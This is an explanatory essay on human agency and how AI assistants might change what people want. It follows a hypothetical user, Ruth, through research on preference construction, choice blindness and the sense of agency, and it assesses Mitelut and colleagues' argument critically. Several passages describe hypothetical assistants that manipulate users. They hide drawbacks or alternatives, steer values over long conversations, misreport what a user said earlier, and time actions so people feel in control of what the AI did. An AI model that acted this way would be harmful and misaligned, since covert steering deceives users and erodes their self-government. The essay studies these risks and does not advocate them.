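# What protects human agency, and how AI systems might change what people want

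## What does it mean for a person to lose agency?

Human agency is a person's actual ability to form goals and achieve them. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how parents, employers, advertisers and governments can weaken it. More recently, some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, have argued that AI systems could also weaken it by changing what people want.

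Ruth has been offered a job in another city. It pays more than her current job, but she would be leaving her sister and most of her friends. She asks an AI assistant whether to take it, returns to the conversation on several evenings, and eventually accepts the offer. Whether that decision was hers depends on a few things that people don't distinguish in everyday speech.

### What Ruth wants, and whether she is in charge of it

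An intention is a settled plan to do something. Ruth may have wished for a change of scene for years, but she forms an intention when she decides to move. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which she can state or show by choosing. A value is a standard by which she judges what is worth wanting, such as staying close to family. It is more general than a preference and usually lasts longer.

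Suppose the assistant tells her that rents in the new city are low, and she then ranks the job higher. Her ranking has changed because her beliefs have. If instead she comes to care less about living near her sister while her beliefs stay the same, she has undergone a preference shift, a change in what she wants. In a real conversation the two are hard to distinguish, since people who learn new facts often start to care about new things.

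Autonomy is governing oneself by wants and values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom. Freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Most accounts also require some competence, such as rational thought and self-control. A person can be autonomous in some parts of life and not in others. A smoker who cannot quit may still govern the rest of his life, and Ruth could lose autonomy in her career while keeping it in her friendships and politics.

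Agency involves both forming a goal and acting on it, so Ruth can lose it at either point. A visa refusal could stop her from moving, however much she wanted to. Or something could interfere earlier, while she is forming the goal, and she then successfully carries out a plan that is not really hers. This second kind of loss is harder to notice because nothing blocks her plan.

Ruth's own feelings are an uncertain guide to whether she has lost agency. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects, and a person can have it without having real control. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) base much of their argument in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* on this difference. They point out that a person can tell when somebody else moves her arm, but the same feeling does not help her detect that somebody else has steered her goals. Ruth would feel that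 she had made the decision herself even if somebody had steered her goals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares a person who lacks autonomy to a president who holds office and signs every law while the army dictates which laws to sign. A person always has the last word on her own actions, because nobody else can initiate them, but she may still not be in control of them. The comparison breaks down because the president and the generals are different people, whereas a person's motives are all in her own head, and it is not obvious what would make one of them foreign to her.

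### Preferences that people build while choosing

For many choices, people have no finished preference for an AI assistant to interfere with. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while someone is asking for them. On Slovic's reading of the evidence, preferences are mostly like baseball pitches that are neither balls nor strikes until the umpire calls them. We therefore can't always describe a loss of agency as tampering, in which Ruth already had a preference and the assistant changed it.

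The best-known evidence comes from gambling. At the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets win nine chips on average. When people had to pick one, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, as did 87% of the people who had picked the safer bet.

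So the ranking depended on the form of the question. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing gives more weight to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a series of experiments to discredit the finding as it applied to economics, but found the reversals anyway. Later teams eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but hardly anyone chooses a job under those conditions. Slovic lists jobs and careers among the choices for which people have no ready-made ranking. If the casino result carries over, an assistant that asks Ruth what salary would make the move worthwhile will push her toward the money, and one that asks which life she would rather have will influence her differently, even though neither question is a trick. According to the publisher's description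 of Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, people construct their preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) reports an experiment very close to Ruth's case. Before learning of any offers, 80 students rated features that a job might have, such as a long commute or a private office. They then chose between two imaginary offers, one with a short commute and a private office, the other with a better salary and more vacation. The experimenters also placed one job in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial district, and location strongly influenced the students' choices. When the short-commute job had the good location, 92% took it, and when the other job had the good location, 72% took that one.

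The students then rated the same features again. Overall, they rated the features of the job they had chosen higher than before and those of the other job lower. The difference in location had affected their ratings of the other features, even though location has no bearing on, for example, how pleasant a private office is. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the difference in location and told another 80 students to hold off deciding because one of the companies might be sold. Students who leaned toward the better-paid job had already shifted their ratings before deciding. Among those who leaned toward the other job, the shift was too small to be statistically significant. At least some of the shift therefore happens while people are still deciding, and is not just a way to justify a choice they have already made.

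These shifts do not last. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) reports that ratings had returned to about where they started after a week, and in a further experiment within 15 minutes. The participants were students choosing between hypothetical jobs, so real decisions may have more lasting effects. Still, the finding gives some reason not to be alarmed when people rearrange their preferences to reach a decision, which is ordinary and not the same as a lasting change of taste. But the decision can still bind someone after the preference fades, as it would if Ruth signed a lease because of a preference that lasted only 15 minutes.

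Slovic also describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor cannot simply present the facts, because she is helping to construct those preferences. She should do so knowingly and without dominating the patient, though MacLean had no simple rules for this. An assistant that takes Ruth through the pros and cons of a job is in much the same position, and so is Ruth's sister.

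Being influenced is not enough to make a person lose agency, because everything anyone does is partly a response to circumstances she did not control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. The difficulty is to distinguish influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree on the clear cases, especially brainwashing and addiction, but disagree about why these undermine self-government.

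### Three tests for a change of wants

#### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked for the answer in a person's attitude to her own desires. People have desires about their desires, and Frankfurt called the important ones second-order volitions. These are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. When it does, his will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have, as teaching notes from Pomona College explain. Frankfurt meant this as an account of free will. Writers on autonomy later adopted it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

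Ruth passes the test if, on reflection, she is content to be moved by her new desire for status. If she wishes the desire would go away, something has gone wrong.

But suppose she has talked to the assistant about work most days for two years, and its replies have consistently praised ambition and treated family ties as sentimentality. She now endorses her wish to move by standards she picked up in the same conversations that produced the wish, so her endorsement is no more independent than the wish itself. Asking whether she endorses that endorsement raises the same problem again, as does every further level of endorsement. Dworkin saw this danger and added a second condition, procedural independence, which requires that nothing influence a person's identification with a desire in a way that makes the identification alien to her. This condition already depends on where the person's attitudes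 came from, as well as what they are now. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some cases meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still fall short of autonomy.

#### An acceptable history

John Christman made the history of a desire central to his account. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers this historical component a crucial advance on Frankfurt and Dworkin. In Christman's 1991 version, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

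This test can be applied to Ruth's two years of conversations by imagining that she read the log as it built up. If she would have told the assistant to stop belittling her family, her ambition fails the test, however fond of it she is now. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose a similar basic condition for AI advice, that a person should at least be able in principle to become aware that her values are shifting. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the new values fit with her central commitments.

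Ruth did not choose the childhood that gave her both her attachment to her sister and the language in which she thinks about it. If an unchosen origin disqualified a want, she would have almost none left. Christman's wording avoids this because it requires only that she would not have resisted acquiring the want. But her upbringing also shaped what she would resist. A girl raised from birth to defer to her elders will probably not resist learning deference, and might not even if she watched it happening. The clause about inhibited reflection is meant to cover such cases, but its effect depends on which kinds of upbringing count as inhibiting.

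Some philosophers try to solve this problem by adding requirements about the content or the conditions of a person's choices, so that someone who willingly enters a life under another's command does not count as autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that autonomy then risks becoming a label for ways of life the theorist approves of. Incompatibilists hold that any cause outside our control undermines autonomy if it determines what we do. That may be right as metaphysics, but if such causes determine everything, it gives Ruth no more reason to worry about the assistant than about her mother. For a child who has talked to an AI assistant since the age of five, the assistant would be part of the child's upbringing, so the hard case about upbringing would also be the case about AI.

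#### No hidden influence

The remaining test is how the person was influenced. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about online manipulation in 2019, treat manipulation as hidden influence and persuasion as open influence through reasons, information or appeals. An assistant that tells Ruth the new job pays better, and shows her the figures, is persuading her. It is manipulating her if its developers have found that people accept more offers when they read the drawbacks of staying first, and have quietly set it to show those first.

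Theorists disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional. Buijsman and colleagues note that Susser and his co-authors emphasise the manipulator's intentions, while Michael Klenk emphasises carelessness. The difference matters for software because perhaps nobody intended its effect on Ruth.

Open influence can also be too much. An assistant might tell her at the outset that it will argue for the move, use only true arguments, and give its sources. But if it can draw on ten years of her messages, give a good answer to every doubt within a second, and never get tired, she may give in on the ninth evening even though nothing was hidden from her. Mitelut and colleagues hold more generally that people can lose agency without being misled, even where the AI system's rewards match their true interests.

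A defender of the test could say that Ruth was convinced by good arguments, and that nothing is wrong with that. Or they could say that such a lopsided contest bypasses her judgement and is therefore manipulation, in which case concealment was never the real test. It seems better to ask whether the same assistant could have talked her into staying just as easily. If it could, we learn little from her agreement about which arguments were good. This is close to another family of theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, according to which people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do.

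The three tests give wrong answers in different cases, which is a reason to keep all of them. If Ruth rejects her new desire on reflection, would have resisted it had she noticed it forming, and acquired it only because she didn't notice, then she has lost some agency on nearly any account. When a change fails only one test, people can reasonably disagree about whether she has lost agency, and they will need to look at the details of the case.

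### The claim about AI

Ruth's assistant runs on a language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. She may have found the vacancy through a recommender system, software that chooses which items to show a person, such as posts, videos or products. Developers can train both with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The reward might come from clicks or from people's ratings of the system's answers.

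Intent alignment means building an AI system that tries to do what its user wants. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because it treats human intent as a fixed starting point when an AI system can help shape it. Suppose Ruth wants work that is well paid, meaningful and near her family, but such jobs are scarce. If an AI system gradually brought her to want only the pay, it could satisfy her more easily.

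They show the contrast in two diagrams, in which arrows stand for influence. The first represents current approaches to safety. Arrows lead out from the human's evaluation of the AI system but none lead in, so nothing in the diagram affects what the human intends. Researchers who take this view try to align the system's goals with the human's intent and to prevent deliberate misuse. In the second diagram, social and biological factors influence the human's intent. The AI system does too, which creates a loop in which the system's behavior affects the intent that guides it.

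In the first diagram, we can check the assistant by comparing its behaviour with what Ruth wants. In the second, the loop lets the assistant influence what she wants, so even a perfect match is no longer good evidence of safety. The assistant may have done what she wanted, or her wishes may have shifted to fit what it did.

The paper also claims that no biological or psychological mechanism reliably prevents people from losing agency. People can keep a sense of agency when they no longer have control. The paper contends that they can also satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and belonging while having very little real power. Reasoning offers little protection either if, as some psychologists believe, its main function is to exchange arguments with other people rather than to find the truth.

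Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being, which means having several valuable goals to choose from and the means to reach them. They later express this as a formula. The three tests measure something different. Ruth might pass all of them and still end up with fewer options, because the job she wholeheartedly wants is in a town with one employer. People do sometimes knowingly choose a narrower life, and counting their options won't settle the disagreement over whether they are losing agency or using it.

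It is hard to deny that intent has causes and that AI can be among them. The claim that alignment research ignores this is overstated. The paper partly concedes this by acknowledging that many researchers study deception and the manipulation of intent, and it presents the picture of an uncaused intent as its own reading of the field. It also grants that needs such as food and shelter may be only partly malleable. Its main concern is AI systems of superhuman intelligence, although it argues that social media algorithms already create intentions as well as serving them. For superhuman systems, it calls the loss of agency a necessary result of optimisation and not just a possible one. The diagrams cannot support that claim, because an arrow from the AI system to Ruth's intent means only that influence can occur, and leaves open how strong it is and which way it pushes.

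One of the authors posted a summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader made a good objection: people value having options and choosing among them by their own reasoning, so an AI system that learned human values properly would learn to protect agency too. The author replied that agency needs priority over other goals, probably outside the ordinary optimisation, and that human values are flexible enough for optimisation pressure to wear them down. The objection looks strongest for a system that learned what Ruth values before it began to influence her. It is weaker for one that keeps learning from her latest reactions, since her desire to keep her options open could fade like any other want.

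To justify the word "reliably", the paper argues that an AI system needs only one dependable way to manipulate people, while people have to block every method. This is persuasive if the system is very capable and its training rewards it for finding such a method. With an ordinary assistant, several defences that each work some of the time might be enough together, provided they do not all fail in the same situations. Psychologists can measure how well each defence works.

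## How do people know that an action or a choice is their own?

Ruth opens a job offer on her laptop, moves the cursor to the "Accept" button and clicks. She has no doubt that she did this, and she would have noticed at once if the cursor had jumped to the button by itself. This feeling of having done something herself gives her some protection against anybody acting in her name. Psychologists know a good deal about how the feeling arises, and they can also produce it in people who did nothing. Most of their experiments involve button presses and cursor movements, but the few that involve choices are better evidence of whether Ruth could notice that somebody had steered her goals.

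### Matching a prediction with a result

The best-known explanation is the comparator model, which comes from research on how the brain controls movement. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* illustrates it with a person turning on a light. She wants the light on, so her brain works out which hand movement would achieve that and sends a command to the muscles. A copy of the command goes to another part of the motor system, which predicts what she will perceive. When her finger reaches the switch and the light comes on, her brain compares this with the prediction. If the two match, she feels that she turned on the light. If the light comes on while her hand is still in the air, they don't match, and she concludes that something else did it.

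The prediction also helps the brain control movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a motor system that relied only on feedback from the senses would be slow to correct its errors. The brain compares the prediction with this feedback outside awareness, so a person has access to the feeling of agency but can't inspect how her brain arrived at it.

Researchers can test the model by delaying or distorting the feedback from a movement. Doing so reduces people's sense of agency, according to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*. The model could also explain why it is hard to tickle yourself, since the brain turns down sensations it has predicted.

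Comparing a predicted movement with the actual one can't be the whole explanation, though. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, describe a study in which surgeons electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during operations. Stimulating the inferior parietal cortex made patients feel that they intended to move. With a stronger current, they reported that they had moved, although they had not. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move without knowing it. The patients who wrongly believed they had moved felt that they had acted, even though there was no actual movement to compare with a prediction.

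### Thoughts that come just before an action

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought people infer that they caused an action in much the same way as they infer other causes. According to his theory of apparent mental causation, a person feels that she caused an action if she thought of it shortly beforehand, the thought fits the action, and she sees no other likely cause. She can feel this even if her thought didn't cause the action.

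Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999 by having a participant share a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Together they moved a cursor around a screen full of small pictures and stopped every so often, and the participant then rated on a sliding scale how far she had intended the stop. She also heard words through headphones during the task. On some trials the partner forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. Participants rated these stops as more intended if they had heard the word "swan" one or five seconds before the stop than if they had heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. The word shifted their feeling of intention but did not create a complete illusion.

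*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes another of Wegner's experiments, in which the participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides while an experimenter behind her reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported feeling some control over the experimenter's arms, especially if they heard each movement announced in advance. Psychologists call this feeling vicarious agency. Emily Pronin and colleagues found in 2006 that it can extend to events that nobody could have caused by thinking. Their participants stuck pins in a voodoo doll that stood for another person, an accomplice of the researchers, who then complained of a headache. Participants were more likely to feel responsible for the headache if the accomplice had first behaved obnoxiously and given them a reason to wish him ill.

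Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI system could exploit this by timing its actions to match people's thoughts, so that they feel in control of events it has caused. Wegner's conditions give some idea of when that would work. If Ruth's assistant announces that it will book a flat viewing and then books one, she thinks of the booking before it happens, but she can also see that the assistant made it. A false feeling of control is more likely when the other cause is hidden, for example if the assistant removes most of the flats from the list before she picks her favourite.

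### Weighing the cues

Moore and Fletcher argue that people use both kinds of evidence, signals from the motor system and cues from outside, and that they give more weight to whichever is more reliable. They borrowed this idea from research on perception. People who judge an object's size by sight and touch rely mostly on sight, but they rely more on touch when experimenters blur the view. For cues numbered 1, 2 and so on, the rule is:

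S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

Here S is the combined estimate, sᵢ is the estimate from one cue alone, and wᵢ is that cue's weight. The cue's variance, σᵢ², measures how much its estimates scatter. A cue with less scatter gets more weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose we score authorship from 0 ("somebody else did it") to 100 ("I did it"). Ruth's motor signals point to 90, with a standard deviation of 10. What she sees on the screen points to 30, with a standard deviation of 20. The motor cue gets a weight of 0.8 and the screen gets 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78, and she feels that she did it. If her motor signals become noisier, with a standard deviation of 40, the weights swap and the estimate falls to 42.

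Moore and Fletcher's full account is Bayesian, so it also includes what the person expected beforehand. In the simplest case, the expectation works like one more cue, and a confident expectation can outweigh contrary evidence. If Ruth strongly expects to be the author, say at 90 with a standard deviation of 10, her estimate in the noisy case rises from 42 to about 79.

Moore and Fletcher support this account with an experiment in which planted thoughts affected people's sense of agency more when the people did not control the movement themselves. They acknowledge that such evidence is indirect, and suggest that a better test would vary the reliability of two cues separately. If they are right, Ruth's feeling that the decision to move to another city is hers would have to rest mainly on outside cues and on her expectation that her thoughts are her own, because such a decision involves hardly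 any motor signal.

### What people do when they feel in control

People asked whether they felt in control may answer by working out what must have happened. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found a less direct measure. Participants watched a fast clock hand, pressed a key when they liked, and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later than it was, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier. When the researchers instead made the finger twitch by magnetically stimulating the brain, the two events seemed further apart than they were. Haggard called the shrinking of the perceived gap intentional binding, and many researchers now use it as a sign that a person feels agency.

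Intentional binding is an imperfect sign of whether people feel in control of an action. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) reports four experiments in which people gradually learned when to act. Binding weakened as they learned, though only under some kinds of feedback and only when the tone was unrelated to the task. If binding simply measured control, we would expect it to strengthen as people got better at the task. Seghezzi and colleagues call the measure widely used but debated.

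Control also differs from coincidence. *The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control* (Penton, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of clapping in a rainstorm. A raindrop hits you every time you clap, but raindrops would hit you anyway. The relevant measure is contingency, the probability of the outcome if you act minus its probability if you don't, which is zero in this example.

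Penton and colleagues asked 56 people to press four keys as randomly as possible. The keys had a 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% chance of making a white dot appear, and in some blocks the dot also appeared without a key press. The dot was worth nothing, so no key led to a better result than another, and the experiment did not test whether people prefer control to better outcomes. Mitelut and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that people prefer actions they control to actions with ideal outcomes, and warn that AI systems could exploit this preference.

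Even the preference for effective keys was slight. People used the 90% key for 26.1% of their presses and the dead key for 24.7%, where an even split would be 25%. When the dot never appeared on its own, they pressed the 90% key about 10 milliseconds faster than the dead one. Contingency affected how quickly people pressed, but Penton and colleagues found no evidence that it affected which key people chose. People may well mildly prefer actions that have an effect, but to test whether they would give up a better result for such an action, an experiment would have to offer them that choice.

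### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University used a card trick to study choices directly. They showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of those six, she secretly handed over the photograph they had rejected.

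Participants noticed 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they saw the other photograph again soon afterwards. Even when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have found something odd, two thirds of the swaps went undetected. People looked at a face they had just rejected and explained why they preferred it. The Lund group call this choice blindness and have also found it with the taste of jam, the smell of tea and moral opinions.

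The participants then chose from the same pairs again, with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the pairs without an earlier swap, but in only 56.6% of the pairs with one. For swaps they had not detected, the figure was 43.8%. So the false feedback affected their later choices, as we might expect if people often construct their preferences while choosing.

How long this effect lasts seems to depend on the topic. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with faces on a computer in Singapore (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*). On the same day, people rated the face they had originally chosen above the other one by 0.38 standard deviations if the researchers had swapped the two, and by 0.91 if they had not. About 16 days later, the margins were 0.55 and 0.58, so the effect had disappeared.

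Changes in political opinions lasted longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people how far they agreed with 12 statements about Swedish health care, schools and the environment. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted about half of the altered ones. A few minutes later they filled in a paper survey that included the same statements. They switched from their original side on 73% of the statements where they had accepted a false answer, and on 10% of those where they had corrected it. After a week, the figures were 41% and 10%.

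Half of the participants also had to explain each answer. Explaining a false answer they had accepted made their opinions move further. They moved about 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 17 for people who had only read the answer aloud. Both figures are relative to answers that people had corrected. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these results. People were most likely to correct an answer when their original opinion was both extreme and confident. Ruth's views on moving are neither, so they are the kind that someone could most easily misreport to her. An assistant that summarised last week's conversation as "you said you were ready for a change" would put her in much the same position as the students, particularly if it then asked her why.

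Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many of these people noticed the swaps and kept quiet. They ran two experiments with 64 people in total, using photographs on a screen, and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them, and participants also failed to report swaps that they had detected. People may prefer to play along if they suspect that the experimenter is tricking them or that they pressed the wrong key.

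The Singapore results give this some support. Participants reported only 17% of the swaps as they happened, but when Taya and colleagues later told them that some people had seen swapped faces, 81% said they had too, though some may have been guessing. Of the 12 people who reported any swap as it happened, only one reported all five. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. People's pupils can react to a surprise they never consciously register, and some comparisons had few participants. In the first experiment, only 11 people contributed unreported swaps.

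The later choices are also hard to explain if participants noticed the swaps and merely kept quiet. If Johansson's participants had known which face they preferred, they should have chosen it again more than 43.8% of the time. Perhaps they spoke up only when they had a strong preference, which would account for part of the difference. But the political results are troubling even if everybody noticed, because a person who knowingly defends an opinion she doesn't hold can still talk herself into it, and participants who gave reasons did shift further. Grassi and colleagues have weakened the claim that people are blind to their own choices, but they have done less to weaken the claim that misreporting someone's preferences to her can change them.

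People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a choice that was their own. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2023), 80 people chose faces by moving a cursor. When the computer swapped the faces but left the cursor alone, participants accepted the wrong face in 77% of trials. When it dragged the cursor to the wrong face, they accepted the result in only 27%. When it did both, the cursor went to the wrong place but the face that appeared there was the one they wanted. Participants rejected that face in 59% of these trials, with great confidence, and were less likely to choose it later.

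This is a problem for the comparator model, and for the argument in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* that the sense of agency depends on whether the outcome matches the person's goal. These people got what they had wanted but rejected it because the movement had felt wrong. Vogel and colleagues point out that earlier experiments gave people a specific goal in advance, such as copying a word exactly, which made success easy to check. A passing preference for one face is a much vaguer standard. They suggest that people may monitor their movements automatically but check outcomes against their goals only with deliberate effort. The results also fit Moore and Fletcher's weighting rule, if motor signals are more precise than people's knowledge of what they wanted.

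### Predicting a choice before the person makes it

In the early 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to use a clock to report when they first felt the urge. They placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Many people concluded that the brain decides first and the person finds out afterwards, which raises the question of whether a machine could detect a person's choice before they are aware of it.

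Chun Siong Soon and colleagues went further in 2008 with a brain scanner. Participants chose freely between a left and a right button, and a computer program learned to predict the choice from patterns of brain activity up to about seven seconds before people were aware of having decided. It was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential in 2012. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down at random. They suggested that a person with no particular reason to move now or later moves when this drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers then line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Since every recording ends with activity high enough to cross the threshold, the average climbs steadily toward it, even though the person had decided nothing when the climb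 began. Share prices would show a similar climb if you averaged them over the weeks before each record high. On this account, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, much closer to the time when people report deciding to move.

Schurger's model was about when people move, so it does not directly explain how Soon's program predicted which button they would press. But with a success rate of 60%, the program seems more likely to have detected a slight leaning than a finished decision. In both experiments, people had no reason to prefer one option over another. Ruth's choice of job depends on reasons that she may still be discovering, so we can learn little from the experiments about choices like hers.

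Mitelut and colleagues nevertheless see decoding as a threat. They propose a "Turing-like" test in which an AI system predicts a person's future choices from her past behaviour, bodily signals and perhaps brain recordings. If the system's accuracy exceeds a certain threshold (their example is 30%), it could be said to pre-empt her agency.

The figure means little without a comparison. With two equally likely options, a coin is right half the time, so a system that scored 30% would be worse than useless. With 1,000 options, 30% would be remarkable. One way to adjust for this is to take the improvement over guessing and divide it by the largest improvement possible:

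(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Soon's result scores (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. A system that was right 30% of the time about a choice among ten equally likely options would score almost the same, 0.22. Chance is also too low a baseline when people have habits. If Ruth takes the tram on nine mornings out of ten, anybody can predict her journey with 90% accuracy by always guessing the tram.

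Predicting a person's choice accurately also does not reduce their agency. Johansson's participants chose the same face again in 93.3% of the honest pairs, so anyone who had written down their first choices could have predicted the second round far better than the proposed test requires. This shows that the participants had fairly stable preferences, not that they lacked agency the second time. Ruth's sister may know that Ruth will take the job before Ruth knows it herself. The prediction begins to matter for Ruth's agency when somebody acts on it, for example by accepting the offer for her or hiding the alternatives. A better test would therefore examine both how accurate a system's predictions are and how the system uses them.

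### Acting through a computer

People often give an AI assistant an instruction and leave the rest to the software. Didion and colleagues studied a very simple version of this with 50 people online. Participants pressed either an arrow key, to choose a direction themselves, or the space bar, which made the computer choose one at random. A synthetic voice then said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way and won or lost points.

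Binding occurred between the key press and the voice, which seemed about 42 milliseconds closer together than they were, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Participants had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response to them but not over what followed from it, whether or not they had chosen the direction. But when asked to judge how far they had caused the movement, they mostly took credit if they had picked a winning direction and mostly declined it if they had pressed the space bar.

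When people stopped to think, they could tell a specific instruction from a vague one that left the decision to the machine, which is fairly good news. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage such reflection, because people can't rely on their immediate feelings to know what they are responsible for. But the computer here had only two options and announced which one it had taken. An assistant that spends an hour comparing flats makes many decisions that Ruth never hears about, so she has much less to reflect on.

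Other experiments suggest that people feel less agency when a machine does more. Didion and colleagues describe earlier research in which a little help from a computer didn't reduce people's sense of agency, but a lot of help did, even though it brought them closer to their goals. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* compared people acting with a human partner to people acting with a computer, and found that binding tracked the sense of agency only in the human pairs. If that finding holds, researchers can't assume that a measure developed for people acting alone or together will work for people using AI.

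People's sense of agency may also depend on who else is involved. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people at an American university about household robots. Their sense of agency fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted autonomously. The sample was tiny and included only three people who weren't women, but the distinction is sensible. Ruth's assistant also involves a third party, the company that trained it, though she is unlikely to think about the company while asking for advice.

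Some developers now ask users about their sense of agency. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) includes a questionnaire on whether features of a creative AI tool, such as its clarifying questions, increased, preserved or diminished that sense. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a tool is frustrating to use, but it cannot establish whether people have more control. The experiments with shared mice and smocks raised participants' sense of agency without giving them more control.

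### Why a borrowed goal feels normal

When Didion's participants could choose, they sent the ghost toward the points in over 99% of trials, because the experimenters had told them to collect as many points as possible. When asked whether they had caused the movement, they correctly said that they had. Nobody would expect them to feel less responsible because the goal had come from someone else, since both the question and the feeling of agency are about what caused the movement.

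The comparator model takes a goal as given and checks whether the movement and its effects turn out as predicted, usually within about a second. If an assistant has persuaded Ruth to want the job, her brain will still plan the click on "Accept", predict the result and find that everything matches. Wegner's inference can cover a longer period, but Ruth would still start from a thought she already has and judge whether the action fits it. Moore and Fletcher's model combines evidence about who produced an action. Someone could in principle extend it to the origin of a goal, but it is hard to say which cues would be reliable.

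*From action intentions to action effects* observes that people rarely have a strong feeling of being in control, but readily notice when an action doesn't go as expected. If what Ruth wants changes, her actions may still go as expected. If the assistant helps her carry out her new plan efficiently, she will have fewer surprises that might make her stop and think.

Mitelut and colleagues are therefore right that the sense of agency does not protect people's goals, although some of the evidence they cite for its weakness is poor. To notice that her goals had changed, Ruth would have to compare what she wants now with what she wanted several months ago. Unless she had written her earlier goals down, she would be relying on memory. When Strandberg's participants were given false reports of opinions they had expressed minutes earlier, they accepted half of them.

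## Do the need for autonomy and resistance to pressure protect free choice?

Ruth could not tell from her sense of agency that somebody had steered her goals, but she might still have objected to being pushed. People have a lasting need to feel that their choices are their own. They also tend to push back when they think someone is taking a choice away from them, which psychologists call reactance. Either of these might lead Ruth to resist if her assistant pressured her.

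### The need to feel that a choice is one's own

According to self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in 1985, everyone has three innate psychological needs. Autonomy is the need to feel able to choose goals and actions that fit your own values and wishes. Competence is the need to feel that what you do has an effect, and relatedness is the need to feel that you belong to a group that accepts you. People seek these experiences even when nobody rewards them for it.

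Ruth acts autonomously, in the theory's sense, if she starts an action herself and endorses it. She can satisfy her need for autonomy while following her sister's advice if she agrees with it. This standard is close to Frankfurt's test of endorsement on reflection and has the same weakness.

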